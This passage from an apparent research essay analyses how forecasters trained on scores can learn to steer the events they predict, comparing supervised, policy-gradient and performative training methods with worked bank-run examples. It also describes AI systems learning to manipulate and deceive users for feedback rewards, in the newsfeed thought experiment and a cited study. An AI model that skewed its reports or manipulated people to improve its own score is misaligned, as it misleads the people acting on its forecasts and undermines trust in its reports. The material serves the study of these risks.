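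Part of this movement would happen without the steering term. The accuracy term alone takes reports above 60 percent to 90 percent and reports below 60 percent to 10 percent. If the forecaster starts at 65 percent, the run is slightly more likely than it reported, so it raises its report, which makes the run more likely again. Each correction is honest, but together they make a run on the bank much more likely. The steering term also moves the final reports away from the honest values, from 10 to 3 percent and from 90 to 100 percent, and lowers the dividing line from 60 to 51.6 percent. A forecaster that starts at 55 percent would end at 10 percent with the accuracy term alone, but ends at 100 percent with the full gradient.

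A smooth response lets a forecaster climb the nearest peak in small steps, but reaching a higher peak elsewhere still requires exploration. At the lower peak, near 3 percent, the forecaster's expected score is −0.078. Reporting 100 percent would raise it to −0.054, but every report between the lower peak and about 92.5 percent scores worse than −0.078. A forecaster whose reports stay close to 3 percent will never sample the higher-scoring reports beyond that range.

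This example depends on a very steep response. In the middle of the curve, raising the forecast by one point makes a run about 1.2 points more likely. None of the election studies measured a slope that steep. Such a response is more plausible for bank runs than in most settings, since each withdrawal gives other depositors a reason to withdraw. But Oesterheld and colleagues chose the function as an illustration and did not fit it to real banks.

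### Limits on the distortion

Oesterheld and colleagues also bounded the misreport without assuming a particular response function. In words, their bound is

misreport ≤ (strength of influence × stake in the outcome) / (sharpness of the score)

where sharpness is the rate at which the score's accuracy term grows as the report moves away from the truth. For a yes-or-no event under the Brier score, the stake is |2p − 1| and the sharpness is 2. If L is the steepest slope of f, then

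|p − f(p)| ≤ L|p − ½| ≤ L/2

With a slope of at most L = 0.1, the best report is within five percentage points of the truth. Under the logarithmic score, the limit is about 0.22L, or 2.2 points. The proof requires only that a small move toward the truth doesn't improve the score, so the bound also holds at lower peaks where ascent gets stuck, such as the bank's report of 3 percent.

A small misreport doesn't mean that the forecaster has had little effect, because the report and the event can move together. For that reason, Oesterheld and colleagues separately bounded the report's distance from the fixed point, which they write as p*. If L is below 1, there is only one fixed point, and

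|p − p*| ≤ (L / (1 − L)) × |p − ½|

For the gentle bank, with a slope of 0.1, this gives exactly the 1.25 points found above. For a slope of 0.6, it allows a distance of 75 points, while the actual distance is 40.

As L approaches 1, the limit becomes useless, and Oesterheld and colleagues proved that no better one exists. They used a response function that almost follows the diagonal. In one version, the only honest report is 80 percent, but a report of zero lowers the event's probability to 2.4 percent. That false report is almost accurate and scores −0.024, compared with −0.16 for the honest one. A forecaster with foresight would choose zero, but under gradient ascent a forecaster that starts at 80 percent stays there, and only one that starts below about 49 percent moves to zero. Judging by the best-scoring report can therefore overstate the risk that a learner that only takes small steps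 will end up at a false report.

For yes-or-no events, a specially designed scoring rule can make the misreport arbitrarily small. But Oesterheld and colleagues proved that when an event has three or more outcomes, any given strength of influence leads to a minimum error that no proper scoring rule can avoid, and that for weak influence this minimum grows at least in proportion to the strength.

The reason is that a report on three outcomes can move in more than one direction. Suppose a forecast covers a run, a government rescue and a quiet week. Under any proper score, some different honest forecasts earn the same average score, and the forecaster can move its report from one toward another. The proof constructs an audience that responds to this movement by making the event more predictable in some other respect. The forecaster therefore misstates one feature to change another, and no scoring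 rule can exclude every audience of this kind. The proof guarantees only a small error, about 0.013 times the strength of influence when that strength is low, so the theorem shows that no rule is perfect but not that the best available rule would be bad.

Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated how large the errors typically are. For yes-or-no events with linear responses, their worst cases matched the bounds exactly for slopes up to 0.5. At steeper slopes, the largest misreport shrank because the response came closer to making any report true.

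For events with five outcomes, they generated 1,000 random linear response functions and searched for the report with the best expected Brier score in each. They stopped 52 runs that took longer than two minutes, leaving 948. The average distance between the best report and the true probabilities was 0.100. An error of this size could mean overstating one outcome by seven percentage points and understating another by seven. The distance was above 0.138 in a quarter of the runs and below 0.042 in another quarter. The best report was farther from the fixed point, at an average distance of 0.152.

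Influence in these simulated worlds was strong. The regression line that Oesterheld and colleagues fitted implies an average strength of about 0.56, where zero means that nobody reacts, and it predicts smaller misreports for weaker influence. The misreport correlated more with the honest forecast's distance from an even spread over the five outcomes (0.41) than with the strength of influence (0.31). This agrees with the two-outcome formula, in which the misreport depends on both the slope and the distance from 50 percent. With the same influence, forecasters can gain more from steering events that are already fairly predictable than from steering toss-ups.

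### Stories of gradual steering

AI safety researchers described gradual steering informally before they had these formulas. One account is in the discussion under John_Maxwell (2019), *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, an essay about an imaginary prediction machine. John_Maxwell argued that the machine would not make self-fulfilling prophecies by default, because it would have no special awareness of itself and, even if its model of the world included a machine that makes predictions, would treat that machine like any other object.

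Abram Demski, who had written the original story about the machine, replied with the example of a suggestible user who often asks the machine what they will do, and tends to do what it predicts if they can see how. The predictions make the user's behaviour slightly more regular. The machine learns the new patterns, especially those that work best as suggestions, and the behaviour becomes more regular still. Demski argued that the machine and the user together carry out an optimisation that the learning algorithm never explicitly searches for.

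The gradient supports Demski's view on self-awareness, because the steering term depends on the report and the slope, and neither requires the machine to know that it is making the predictions. John_Maxwell's argument applies better to a machine that plans its influence in advance. In the same discussion, Lukas Finnveden made the related objection that if the machine's predictions affect its training data, training should favour versions that find fixed points, at least "in the limit of search and exploration". Gradual influence weakens that condition, because a forecaster can start moving long before it has explored everything.

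The mathematics gives less support to the idea that the user's behaviour will keep getting more regular. Suppose the user cooks at home on 60 percent of evenings, and the machine's forecasts influence them with a slope of 0.1. As with the gentle bank, the process stops when the forecast reaches 61.25 percent and the user cooks on 60.125 percent of evenings. If the machine followed only the accuracy term, nothing would change, since a forecast of 60 percent is already accurate.

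A spiral needs an extra condition. A response curve like the bank's would be enough, because tracking the user accurately could then move them from one fixed point to another. Habit would also be enough. Suppose that the user's behavior in one month becomes their natural inclination in the next, and that the machine settles on its best-scoring forecast each month. With a slope of 0.1, the user's distance from even odds then grows by 1.25 percent a month, and they go from cooking on 60 percent of evenings to 90 percent in 112 months. With a slope of 0.3, the same change takes eight months. Honest forecasts would leave the user at 60 percent, so the steering term accounts for all of the change in this version.

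In another thought experiment, a company wants to show people unbiased news. Readers can label each story as biased or unbiased, and the company rewards its system for the number of "unbiased" labels it gets over the following month. The system first learns that some readers are easy to please. For some, one blatantly biased story makes twenty others look fair by comparison. It then learns that some stories change what readers believe, and it starts to push particular groups toward beliefs that make them easy to please. Eventually it has a general method that works on nearly everyone. The system never makes a first attempt to deceive anyone, because from the start it is doing what earns the labels. The example is therefore an objection to the view that an AI system's first attempts at deception will be clumsy enough to catch.

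Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) later studied a similar situation in *Targeted Manipulation and Deception Emerge when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. Their main result was that training language models on feedback from simulated users led to targeted manipulation and deception.

The newsfeed resembles a forecaster with marginal influence in that each improvement builds on the last, but it still needs exploration. The trick with the biased story is a discrete combination that the system has to try at least once. This is easy only because the company has billions of readers, some of whom will receive that combination by chance and respond to it.

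The newsfeed system's reward also lacks the accuracy term. A forecaster that exaggerates loses some of its score whenever the event goes the other way, and when the slope is gentle, this loss soon stops the drift. The newsfeed system loses nothing when a story is biased but readers call it unbiased, so its reward does not correct the bias in the same way. We therefore can't infer from the newsfeed that a forecaster with slight influence will become more and more manipulative.

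In one respect, though, the forecaster is better placed to steer. The newsfeed system benefits from changing a reader's beliefs only because the company counts labels for a whole month. If the system were rewarded for each story's label separately, it would gain nothing from a story's effect on how the reader judged later ones. A forecast affects the same event that determines its score, so a forecaster can gain from steering even if its training rewards each forecast separately and gives it no reason to plan ahead.

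## Which training methods follow the influence and which ignore it

The full gradient contains the influence slope, but a forecaster in training has only a record of its reports, their outcomes and their scores. Training methods that treat the outcome as dependent on the report recover the steering term from that record without anyone intending it, while methods that treat the outcome as fixed drop the term.

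### Two updates from the same outcome

Take the bank whose depositors respond strongly, with f(p) = 0.24 + 0.6p, so that the honest report is 60 percent.

In ordinary *supervised training*, the developer waits for the outcome y, treats it as a constant, and calculates how a slightly different report would have scored against it. Under the Brier score, the update to the report is proportional to

d/dp [−(p − y)²] = 2(y − p)

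Since y is 1 with probability f(p) and 0 otherwise, this averages

2(f(p) − p)

which is the accuracy term alone. The slope drops out because the calculation compares every alternative report with the outcome that followed the actual one.

A *score-function* method works differently. (The name comes from a statistical term for the derivative of a log-probability, and has nothing to do with scoring rules.) The simplest example is REINFORCE, the basic form of policy gradient. Suppose the forecaster draws each report from a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ, and training adjusts m. After a report p and an outcome y, the mean moves in proportion to

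(S(p, y) − b) × (p − m)/σ²

where b is the baseline, so the mean moves toward reports that beat it. A baseline that depends on neither the report nor its outcome cancels out on average, which leaves

E[S(p, f(p)) × (p − m)/σ²] = d/dm E[S(p, f(p))]

The right-hand side is the gradient of the score the forecaster earns, including each report's effect on the event. When σ is small, it is close to the full gradient at a report of m, so it includes the steering term even though nobody has measured f.

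To see where it comes from, suppose the forecaster reports either 55 or 65 percent each week, at random.

| Report | Chance of a run after it | Average score | Average score if the chance were 60% either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 57% | −0.2455 | −0.2425 |
| 65% | 63% | −0.2335 | −0.2425 |

If the forecasts had no effect on the outcome, reports of 55 and 65 would be equally far from the truth and score the same. Because the forecasts do have an effect, the report of 65 scores better by 0.012, so REINFORCE makes it more common. The supervised update averages +0.04 after a report of 55 and −0.04 after a report of 65, so it leaves the forecaster at 60.

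In *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson explain that supervised training averages the gradient of the score, while a policy gradient estimates the gradient of the average score. The two agree only if the report doesn't affect the probabilities used for averaging. Like Oesterheld and colleagues in Appendix D.3 of their paper, they conclude that the supervised update leads toward fixed points under suitable conditions, and that policy gradients lead to the performative optimum. In practice, a policy gradient may still stop at a local peak, as in the bank run with two peaks.

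A policy gradient can also omit the steering term if the scored report is not the one people read. Suppose the newspaper draws two reports independently, prints one and scores the other against what happens. The scored report then has no effect on its own outcome, so its average update contains only the accuracy term. Oesterheld and colleagues connect this to *decoupled approval*, a reinforcement learning method that separately draws the action to carry out and the action to evaluate.

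### Training with the outcome held fixed

Machine learning software has a command, usually called *stop-gradient* or *detach*, that treats a quantity as given by keeping its value but setting its derivative to zero. Supervised training on real events has the same effect without the command, because the outcome is recorded as a 0 or 1 with no derivative.

Besides taking gradient steps, a developer can train with the outcome held fixed through *repeated retraining*. The developer gathers a batch of outcomes under the current report, finds the report that fits them best, publishes it and starts again. With a strictly proper score and plenty of data, the best fit to outcomes produced under report p is f(p), so each round replaces p with f(p). If a newspaper's first forecast is 90 percent, its next forecasts are 78, about 71 and about 66 percent, and they approach 60.

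Retraining can overshoot when the public reacts strongly against forecasts. If f(p) = 1.1 − 1.2p near 50 percent, a report of 55 percent produces a probability of 44 percent. Retraining to 44 percent produces about 57 percent, and the next round gives 41 percent. Each round lands farther from the honest report of 50 percent. Small gradient steps would settle at 50 percent, because each one moves the report only part of the way toward the latest outcomes.

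*No-regret learning* belongs in the same group, at least in the version that Oesterheld and colleagues analyse. The learner's *regret* is the gap between its total score and what the best adviser would have scored on the same outcomes. An adviser can know the event's probability after each report but cannot change what happened, so the best advice is always f(p). Under mild conditions, the learner's average regret goes to zero exactly when its average misreport does, though the learner may keep switching between several honest reports. If each adviser were instead scored on the outcomes that its own advice would have produced, average regret would go to zero only for learners that approached the performative optimum.

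The update rule alone doesn't determine what a trained model will do once it understands its own influence. A forecaster trained on historical data might learn a good model of the world and learn to report what that model implies. After deployment, its report changes what it should believe. Treutlein and Hudson represent this as a game between two parts of the forecaster. One part chooses the report p that scores best given the current belief q, and the other sets q to match f(p). The game's equilibria are exactly the fixed points. But if the reporting part chose first and anticipated how the belief would respond, it would pick the performative optimum. Which of these a model resembles depends on what it learned.

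The protection also applies only to the update itself. If an outer layer of training selects set-ups by the scores they actually achieve, it can still reintroduce steering.

### A predictor with two self-fulfilling answers

The same distinction explains why one early argument about steering failed. *Predictors as Agents*, an essay about systems trained purely to predict, imagines a model that predicts what it will see through a video camera in an AI laboratory. Some of its predictions are self-fulfilling because the researchers consult them. For example, Bob suspects his colleague Alice of plotting against him. If the model predicts that Alice will denounce him, he spreads rumours about her and she denounces him. If it predicts that she will support him, he makes peace with her and she supports him. The essay originally concluded that the model would choose whichever future was easier to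 predict.

An update at the top of the essay withdraws this conclusion. Suppose a *generative model*, which learns to produce examples like those in its data, predicts the denouncement 70 percent of the time and the support 30 percent. Since each prediction comes true, the new data contain the same 70/30 split, and the model already matches it. If r is the share of denouncements, the average gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to r is

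r × (1/r) − (1 − r) × (1/(1 − r)) = 0

whatever the value of r. Even if the support scenario is much easier to describe in detail, training only improves the model's description of each scenario. It doesn't make the easier one more frequent.

The proportions can still drift by chance. If 73 of the next 100 cases happen to be denouncements, a model that matches them moves to 73 percent, and nothing moves it back to 70. A model that kept copying each batch exactly would eventually predict only one scenario, with a 70 percent chance that it was the denouncement. According to the essay's update, the learner's own biases should also matter, giving simpler self-fulfilling predictions more weight. That could produce odd behaviour, but it isn't a search for predictable outcomes.

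The original argument was wrong about likelihood training, but it is roughly right about reinforcement learning, so the retraction doesn't apply there. Suppose a developer rewards each sampled prediction for how well it described what followed, and predictions of denouncement score −2 on average while predictions of support score −1. The overall average is −1.7, so predictions of support beat it by 0.7 and predictions of denouncement fall short by 0.3. Provided that the model sometimes samples both predictions, a policy gradient therefore shifts it toward support until it predicts little else.

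### Learned scores for whole reports

Some reinforcement learning methods learn a *Q-function*, which estimates how much reward each action will bring, and then choose the action with the highest estimate. For a forecaster, the action is the whole report. If training draws reports at random and records their scores, the estimate for a report p approaches S(p, f(p)), which includes the report's effect on the event. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that the report with the highest estimate is then a performative optimum.

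For the strongly responding bank, the estimates would approach

0.2p² − 0.12p − 0.24

The estimate is highest for a report of 100 percent. A forecaster that chose reports by these estimates would jump directly there from the honest 60 percent. It would normally need to have tried 100 percent before, although a flexible estimate could also extrapolate from the scores of reports near 60.

A learner that chooses its report by predicting scores doesn't always steer the outcome. Suppose it estimates the event's probability from the question alone, then calculates which report would score best at that probability. It will report its estimate, because the estimate stays the same whichever report it considers. The learner steers when its predicted outcome varies with the report.

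### Influence through a reputation

So far, each report has affected only its own event. A forecaster can also affect events through its *policy*, its general way of turning questions into reports. Depositors might mostly ignore this week's figure but remember that the newspaper usually sounds alarmed about banks of this kind. Each report then has some influence, and the newspaper's reputation has a separate influence that no single report can change much.

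Write m for the newspaper's usual report, and suppose that

f(p, m) = 0.24 + 0.2p + 0.4m

When the newspaper reports its usual figure, p equals m and the total slope is 0.6, as before. But an ordinary policy gradient compares reports that the same policy produced, and depositors read all of them with the same reputation in mind. The comparison can therefore reveal only the slope of 0.2. The full gradient has a further part:

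d/dm E[S(p, f(p, m))] = (what the policy gradient estimates) + E[0.4 × (2p − 1)]

Starting from the honest 60 percent, the three kinds of update lead to very different places.

| Update | Final report | Chance of a run | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome held fixed | 60% | 60% | −0.240 |
| Ordinary policy gradient | 70% | 66% | −0.226 |
| Gradient that includes the reputation | 100% | 84% | −0.160 |

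The ordinary policy gradient stops early because it leaves out two thirds of the influence. More exploration wouldn't fix this, because even sampling every possible report each week would miss the effect of a lasting change in the forecaster's reporting habits. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, the incentive to build an alarming reputation is present but hidden from this kind of training. Choosing between whole policies by their long-run scores could reveal it.

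Influence of this kind is common outside forecasting. *Performative Policy Gradient* (Basu, Das and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bank that approves loans by credit score. The bank's overall approval rate gradually changes how much money people in the area have, and so changes the scores of later applicants, though no single decision has a noticeable effect on that population.

### Methods that add the missing terms

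Most researchers who study performative learning want the performative optimum, the model that performs best once its own influence on outcomes is counted. For example, a shop will lose money if its method for setting prices ignores that higher prices reduce demand. Researchers have therefore developed methods to account for the part of this influence that ordinary training leaves out. The same methods would make a forecaster steer outcomes more completely.

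Basu and colleagues work with reinforcement learning in its general form. An agent in a state s takes an action a, receives a reward r and moves to a new state s′ with probability P. In their version, both r and P depend on the agent's policy π. They prove that the gradient of the agent's long-run value is

E Σ γᵗ [A × (∇log π(a|s) + ∇log P(s′|s, a)) + ∇r(s, a)]

where γ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards, t counts the steps, and the *advantage* A is how much better the action is than the policy's average. The first piece, A × ∇log π, is the ordinary policy gradient. The second accounts for how a change of policy alters the environment's transitions, and the third for how it alters the rewards themselves.

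For the newspaper, the new state is whether the run happens, so the second piece includes the effect of reputation. At a report of 60 percent, the ordinary policy gradient is 0.04 and reputation adds 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. The total, 0.12, equals the gradient for the bank where a single report had the whole slope of 0.6.

To compute the extra pieces, the PePG algorithm needs a differentiable description of how the environment responds to the policy, which an ordinary policy gradient does not need. The convergence proof also assumes that rewards are bounded and that rewards and transitions respond smoothly to the policy, meaning that a small change in policy changes them only slightly and the rate of change doesn't jump. Reputations that build up gradually could satisfy the smoothness assumption, but a regulator that freezes withdrawals as soon as a newspaper's average forecast passes 70 percent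 would violate it.

Even then, the guarantee is loose. Basu and colleagues prove that PePG gets close to the optimum, but with an error that more training does not remove. In their general result, this error grows with 1/(1 − γ)² and with how poorly the current policy covers the situations that the best policy would visit. It disappears if the environment gradually stops responding to the policy. For a more specific family of environments, they reduce the error to R/(1 − γ), where R is the largest possible reward. Since rewards lie between −R and R, this is still half of 2R/(1 − γ), the most by which any policy can fall short of the best one.

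The experimental results for PePG are more encouraging. Basu and colleagues ran each algorithm for 1,000 iterations with 20 random seeds on a *gridworld*, a small simulated environment made of squares. PePG reached an average value of about 18, and a version with a bonus for varied behaviour reached about 11. The most stable of the older methods, which repeatedly optimises against the current environment, stayed near zero. Its behaviour hardly changed between iterations, while PePG's was still changing at the end. The gap shows how much a learner can gain from its effect on the environment, although the researchers tested only one environment and built the influence into it.

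A learner can also estimate policy-level influence without a model of the environment. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) alters the policy slightly in two opposite directions, deploys both versions and compares their total rewards. Each version produces its own environment, so the difference includes reputation-like effects. The paper proves that repeating this leads to the performative optimum if the environment responds smoothly and a term that rewards varied behaviour outweighs that response.

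*Performative gradient descent*, or PerfGD, makes a similar comparison using deployments that have already happened. Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, start with supervised updates and add an estimate of the missing part:

1. Deploy the model several times with ordinary updates in between, and record its settings and the data that followed each time.
2. Divide the changes in the data by the changes in the settings to estimate how the data respond.
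3. Use this estimate to calculate the steering term, and add it to the ordinary gradient.

Suppose runs occurred in 60 percent of weeks while the newspaper reported 60 percent, and in 61.2 percent of weeks after it moved to 62 percent. The estimated slope is 0.012/0.02 = 0.6, which gives a steering term of 0.12 at the original report. Because the method compares whole periods, this slope also includes the effect of the newspaper's reputation.

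Izzo and colleagues simulate a seller who sets prices for five goods, with demand for each falling as its price rises. Repeated retraining keeps every price at the maximum because it treats demand as fixed, and a higher price would then always earn more. PerfGD accounts for the effect of price on demand and finds the prices with the highest revenue. In a simulated spam filter, where spammers adapt to the filter, PerfGD lowers the loss by about 9 percent compared with gradient steps that ignore the adaptation.

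PerfGD works only if the general form of the data's distribution is known, such as a bell curve whose centre moves. It also needs at least as many past deployments as the model has adjustable parameters, which is feasible for a single reported number but not for a language model with billions of parameters. It becomes less reliable as it approaches a solution, because successive models grow more alike and step 2 then divides noisy differences in the data by very small differences in the parameters.

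Hamaguchi, Hikima and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems*, point out that the guarantees for PerfGD mainly cover a one-dimensional bell curve of fixed width. Their method works for many more distributions because it deploys two slightly altered models for every parameter before each update. A newspaper could do this with a few settings, such as how far to exaggerate its forecasts, but it would have to measure its influence on purpose, because ordinary training doesn't include that step.

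### How developers train today's forecasters

A language model usually gives its forecast as text, after written reasoning. Developers can't differentiate the Brier score through the sampled words, so they can't directly apply the supervised update to the report. They have mostly used score-function methods instead.

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, and later added 100,000 generated questions. The reward was the negative Brier score. They compared several policy-gradient methods, including *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which uses a group's average score as the baseline. Averaging seven forecasts from their best model gave a Brier loss of 0.190, better than the 0.202 of OpenAI's much larger o1 model. The market's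 prices were better still, at 0.151.

Later papers kept the same basic update. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model with five proper scores and eight answers per question. Training on the Brier score lowered the model's Brier loss on new questions from 0.186 to 0.165. Ye and colleagues also use a version of GRPO with the Brier score, as do Han and colleagues.

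So today's forecasters mostly receive the kind of update that can include the steering term. The term is absent mainly because the training questions have already resolved, which makes their influence slope zero.

Some systems reward something other than outcomes. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) describes forecasters trained with GRPO and PPO, a related policy-gradient method, on rewards that another language model assigns using a rubric. If a rubric covers only the quality of the research and reasoning, the forecaster gets no direct reward for making the event more predictable, but it does have a reason to impress the grader.

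Forecasters can also become overconfident in training for reasons unrelated to influence. Standard GRPO divides each answer's advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Ye and colleagues show that, in large groups, this pulls reports toward a distorted probability, calculated by dividing each outcome's true probability by the spread of scores under that outcome. Suppose an event has an 80 percent chance and the model's reports vary slightly around 80. If the event happens, the Brier scores of those reports differ little. If it doesn't, they differ four times as much. Dividing by the spread therefore reduces the rarer outcome's effect on training, which pushes the reports as if the true probability were about 94 percent. The distortion grows as the reports rise.

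This looks much like steering under an upward-sloping response, since both push reports away from 50 percent. When Turtel and colleagues used standard GRPO without safeguards, 39 percent of the model's forecasts were below 10 or above 90 percent, compared with 8 percent when they left out the division. The questions were historical, so the model could not have influenced the outcomes. Overconfidence after training is therefore weak evidence of steering unless the developer has ruled out the division as the cause.

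In a live system such as the one Han and colleagues built, the slope would no longer be zero if people read the forecasts in time to act on them. The choice of baseline in the update would then matter. Subtracting the average of a group of reports that share one outcome can cancel the steering term, while a baseline that doesn't depend on the outcome leaves it in.

The incentive to steer the outcome would also depend on how the developer assigns credit over time. Ye and colleagues have their model forecast the same event on several dates, and reward each forecast only for its own score. Suppose a forecast on Monday made a run more predictable and so improved the scores of the forecasts on Wednesday and Friday. Monday's update would include the gain in Monday's score, but not the gains on the other two days. Rewarding each forecast for the week's total score instead would strengthen the incentive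 to steer early.

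## How rarely tried actions hold learning back

A policy gradient detects a forecast's influence only by comparing reports that the forecaster actually makes. Under all-or-nothing influence, nearly all of those reports leave the event's probability unchanged, so the speed of learning depends on how often the forecaster happens to make one that changes it. Such a report may give a number above some threshold, which ordinary variation can reach by chance, or contain a phrase that the model very rarely writes.

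### A threshold outside the usual range

Suppose that depositors react only to reports above 70 percent, and that such a report adds 0.2 to the probability of a run. The forecaster draws its reports from a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ, and the threshold lies a distance d above the mean. If crossing it raises the expected score by Δ, the crossings contribute this much to the gradient for m:

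Δ × (0.4/σ) × exp(−d²/2σ²)

The chance of a crossing falls in roughly the same way.

| Distance d/σ | Chance that a report crosses | Reports per crossing | Gradient compared with its value at d = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 6 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.023 | 44 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.0013 | 740 | 0.011 |
| 5 | 0.0000003 | 3.5 million | 0.000004 |

Because the exponent contains the square of the distance, each further step away shrinks the gradient by a larger factor than the last. Going from one standard deviation to two makes the gradient about 4.5 times smaller, while going from three to five makes it about 3,000 times smaller.

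The gradient from rare crossings never quite reaches zero, but the accuracy term opposes it as soon as the mean leaves the honest report. Suppose runs happen in 55 percent of weeks when reports stay below the threshold. A report of 75 percent would cross the threshold and raise the probability to 75 percent, so it would also be accurate, and it would score 0.06 better on average. Whether gradient ascent gets there from 55 percent depends on the spread of the reports. With a standard deviation of 5 points, the mean rises by half a point and stops, because the accuracy term cancels the small push from the rare crossings. With a standard deviation of 6 points, the push remains stronger than the accuracy term until the mean passes the threshold. The mean then settles near 80 percent, and a run happens in about 74 percent of weeks.

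This calculation holds the spread fixed, but ordinary training would shrink it, because variation in the reports adds σ² to the forecaster's Brier penalty. If each update moves the mean and the spread by a tenth of their gradients, a spread of 6 points falls below 5 within two updates, and the forecaster returns to an honest 55 percent. An entropy bonus, which rewards varied outputs, would slow this narrowing.

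Reaching a threshold can lower the forecaster's score. If the bank is healthy and the probability of a run is normally 10 percent, a report of 70 percent raises it only to 30 percent. That report scores −0.37 on average, compared with −0.09 for an honest report of 10 percent, so training would discourage the forecaster from reporting 70 percent again.

### Why sampling works across a jump

The influence slope in this example is zero on both sides of the threshold, but the gradient for m is not zero. The difference comes from the order of averaging and differentiating.

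Suppose the sampled reports have a mean of 65 percent and a standard deviation of 5 points. A developer who knew the response function could calculate how each report's expected score would change if the report moved slightly, then average the results. None of these results would include the steering term, because slightly changing a report of 64 or 73 percent has no effect on depositors. A score-function method such as REINFORCE instead compares the scores of whole reports. One report in six crosses the threshold, those reports tend to score better, and the update makes them more common.

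The two procedures agree on average when the response is smooth. They disagree when it has a jump, because raising the mean moves a few reports from just below the threshold to just above it, which changes their expected scores by the full height of the jump. The derivative at any single report doesn't include this change.

Robotics researchers face the same choice. They can differentiate through some physics simulators, but contact between objects makes the motion change abruptly. Suh and colleagues (2022), in *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?*, analysed when differentiation beats score-function sampling. According to *Backpropagating Through Simulation* (2026), they identified two key factors: the smoothness of the reward and how strongly the simulated dynamics pass on small changes.

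Score-function methods need many samples. When the threshold is five standard deviations away, the average gradient still points toward it, but a learner would typically make millions of reports before one reached it.

### A phrase the model almost never writes

A phrase has no distance from the usual reports in this sense, only a probability. Let π be the chance that a forecast contains the lever, and let forecasts with the lever score Δ higher on average. A *softmax* policy turns adjustable numbers into probabilities, and with two options it needs only one number, θ:

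π = 1/(1 + e^(−θ))

The gradient of the expected score with respect to θ is

Δ × π(1 − π)

A rare lever makes this gradient small, because the lever earns its extra score only when it appears. The same factor enters again when θ changes π, since a given change in θ moves a small probability only slightly. With a step size of η, each update therefore raises π by about

ηΔ × π²(1 − π)²

While π is small, this means that 1/π falls by about ηΔ per update. It starts at 1/π₀, where π₀ is the lever's initial probability, so the lever becomes common after roughly

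1/(ηΔπ₀) updates

With a step size of 1 and a gain of 0.1, a lever that starts in 1 percent of forecasts reaches half of them after about 1,080 updates. One that starts in 0.1 percent takes about 10,100 updates, and one that starts in one forecast per million takes 10 million. In each case, about half of the updates are spent on the first doubling, such as from 1 to 2 percent, so a developer who checked the model halfway through would see almost no sign of the faster growth to come. The climb from 10 to 50 percent takes only 133 updates.

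These figures follow the average update, but a real learner has to draw the lever before it can reinforce it. The chance that N forecasts never contain it is

(1 − π₀)^N

which is close to e^(−π₀N). Consider a training run with 10,000 questions and eight answers to each. A lever with a probability of one in 10,000 would almost certainly turn up, but one with a probability of one in a million would have a 92 percent chance of never appearing.

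Large developers draw far more samples than that. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a four-week reinforcement learning run, mainly for coding, reasoning and agent tasks, that generated over 100 million *rollouts*, or complete attempts at a task. If a forecaster trained on that scale, the one-in-a-million lever would appear about 100 times. A lever would need a probability below about one in 2 billion to have a 95 percent chance of never appearing.

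A lever that appears 100 times during the run might still not be learned. If each update used 1,000 rollouts, the run would contain 100,000 updates, and at the step size and gain above, the lever would become only 1 percent more common. With steps 100 times larger, its frequency would start to rise quickly at about the end of the run. The formula is therefore better for comparing levers than for predicting when one will become common.

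### When several acts have to coincide

Some levers require several acts in the same forecast, like the earlier combination of a high number, a call to act today and a statement that a competing bank is safe. If k acts each appear independently with probability q, the full combination appears with probability q^k. If each act also has its own softmax parameter and no act has any effect alone, the parameters all rise together, and take-off needs about 1/(kηΔq^k) updates.

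| Acts needed, each in 1 percent of forecasts | Forecasts per full combination | Updates before take-off, if ηΔ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| 3 | 1 million | 3.3 million |

How rare the combination is depends heavily on whether the acts occur independently. A language model tends to write coherent text, so a forecast that includes a call for depositors to act today is more likely than others to include a high number. If the first act appears in 1 percent of forecasts and each of the other two follows half the time, the combination appears once in 400 forecasts. If the three acts were independent and each appeared in 1 percent of forecasts, it would appear once in a million.

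The acts may instead each lower the score when taken separately. For example, the sentence "withdraw your money today" lowers it when the forecast reports 5 percent. If that sentence starts in 1 percent of forecasts and nearly always appears with a number that low, its frequency halves in about 120 updates. Training then makes the combination that would raise the score rarer before the forecaster has ever tried it.

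Agarwal and colleagues (2021) analysed a more extreme version of this problem in reinforcement learning theory, a chain of states with a reward only at the far end. A learner that acts more or less at random keeps falling back, so its chance of reaching the reward shrinks exponentially with the length of the chain. The gradient and its higher derivatives shrink exponentially too, so measuring the curvature as well as the slope wouldn't help much. A developer who watched only the size of the gradient might think that training had finished when the learner was still far from the best policy.

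Li and colleagues showed that softmax policy gradient can take exponential time even with exact gradients and a reasonable starting policy. They used a specially constructed environment, but their result shows that more samples will not always solve the problem.

Guarantees of faster convergence exist, but they give little information about language models. For one family of environments, Basu and colleagues' bound on the number of updates their algorithm needs grows with the square of the number of possible actions. A forecaster's action is a whole text, and a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10⁹⁴ texts of 20 words.

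### Behaviours that spread without a reward of their own

The calculations so far treat the lever as a separate choice with its own parameter. A neural network uses the same parameters for many outputs, so reinforcing one output can also change the probability of others that never appeared in training.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give a formula that covers this. Let s be the amount of some trait in an output, and let ω be the factor by which an update multiplies that output's probability. If the trait depends only on the output's text, its average level changes by

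Cov(ω, s)

Biologists use the same expression, from the Price equation, to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait from one generation to the next. For a lever, s is 1 if the output contains it and 0 otherwise, so the covariance becomes

π(1 − π) × (average ω with the lever − average ω without it)

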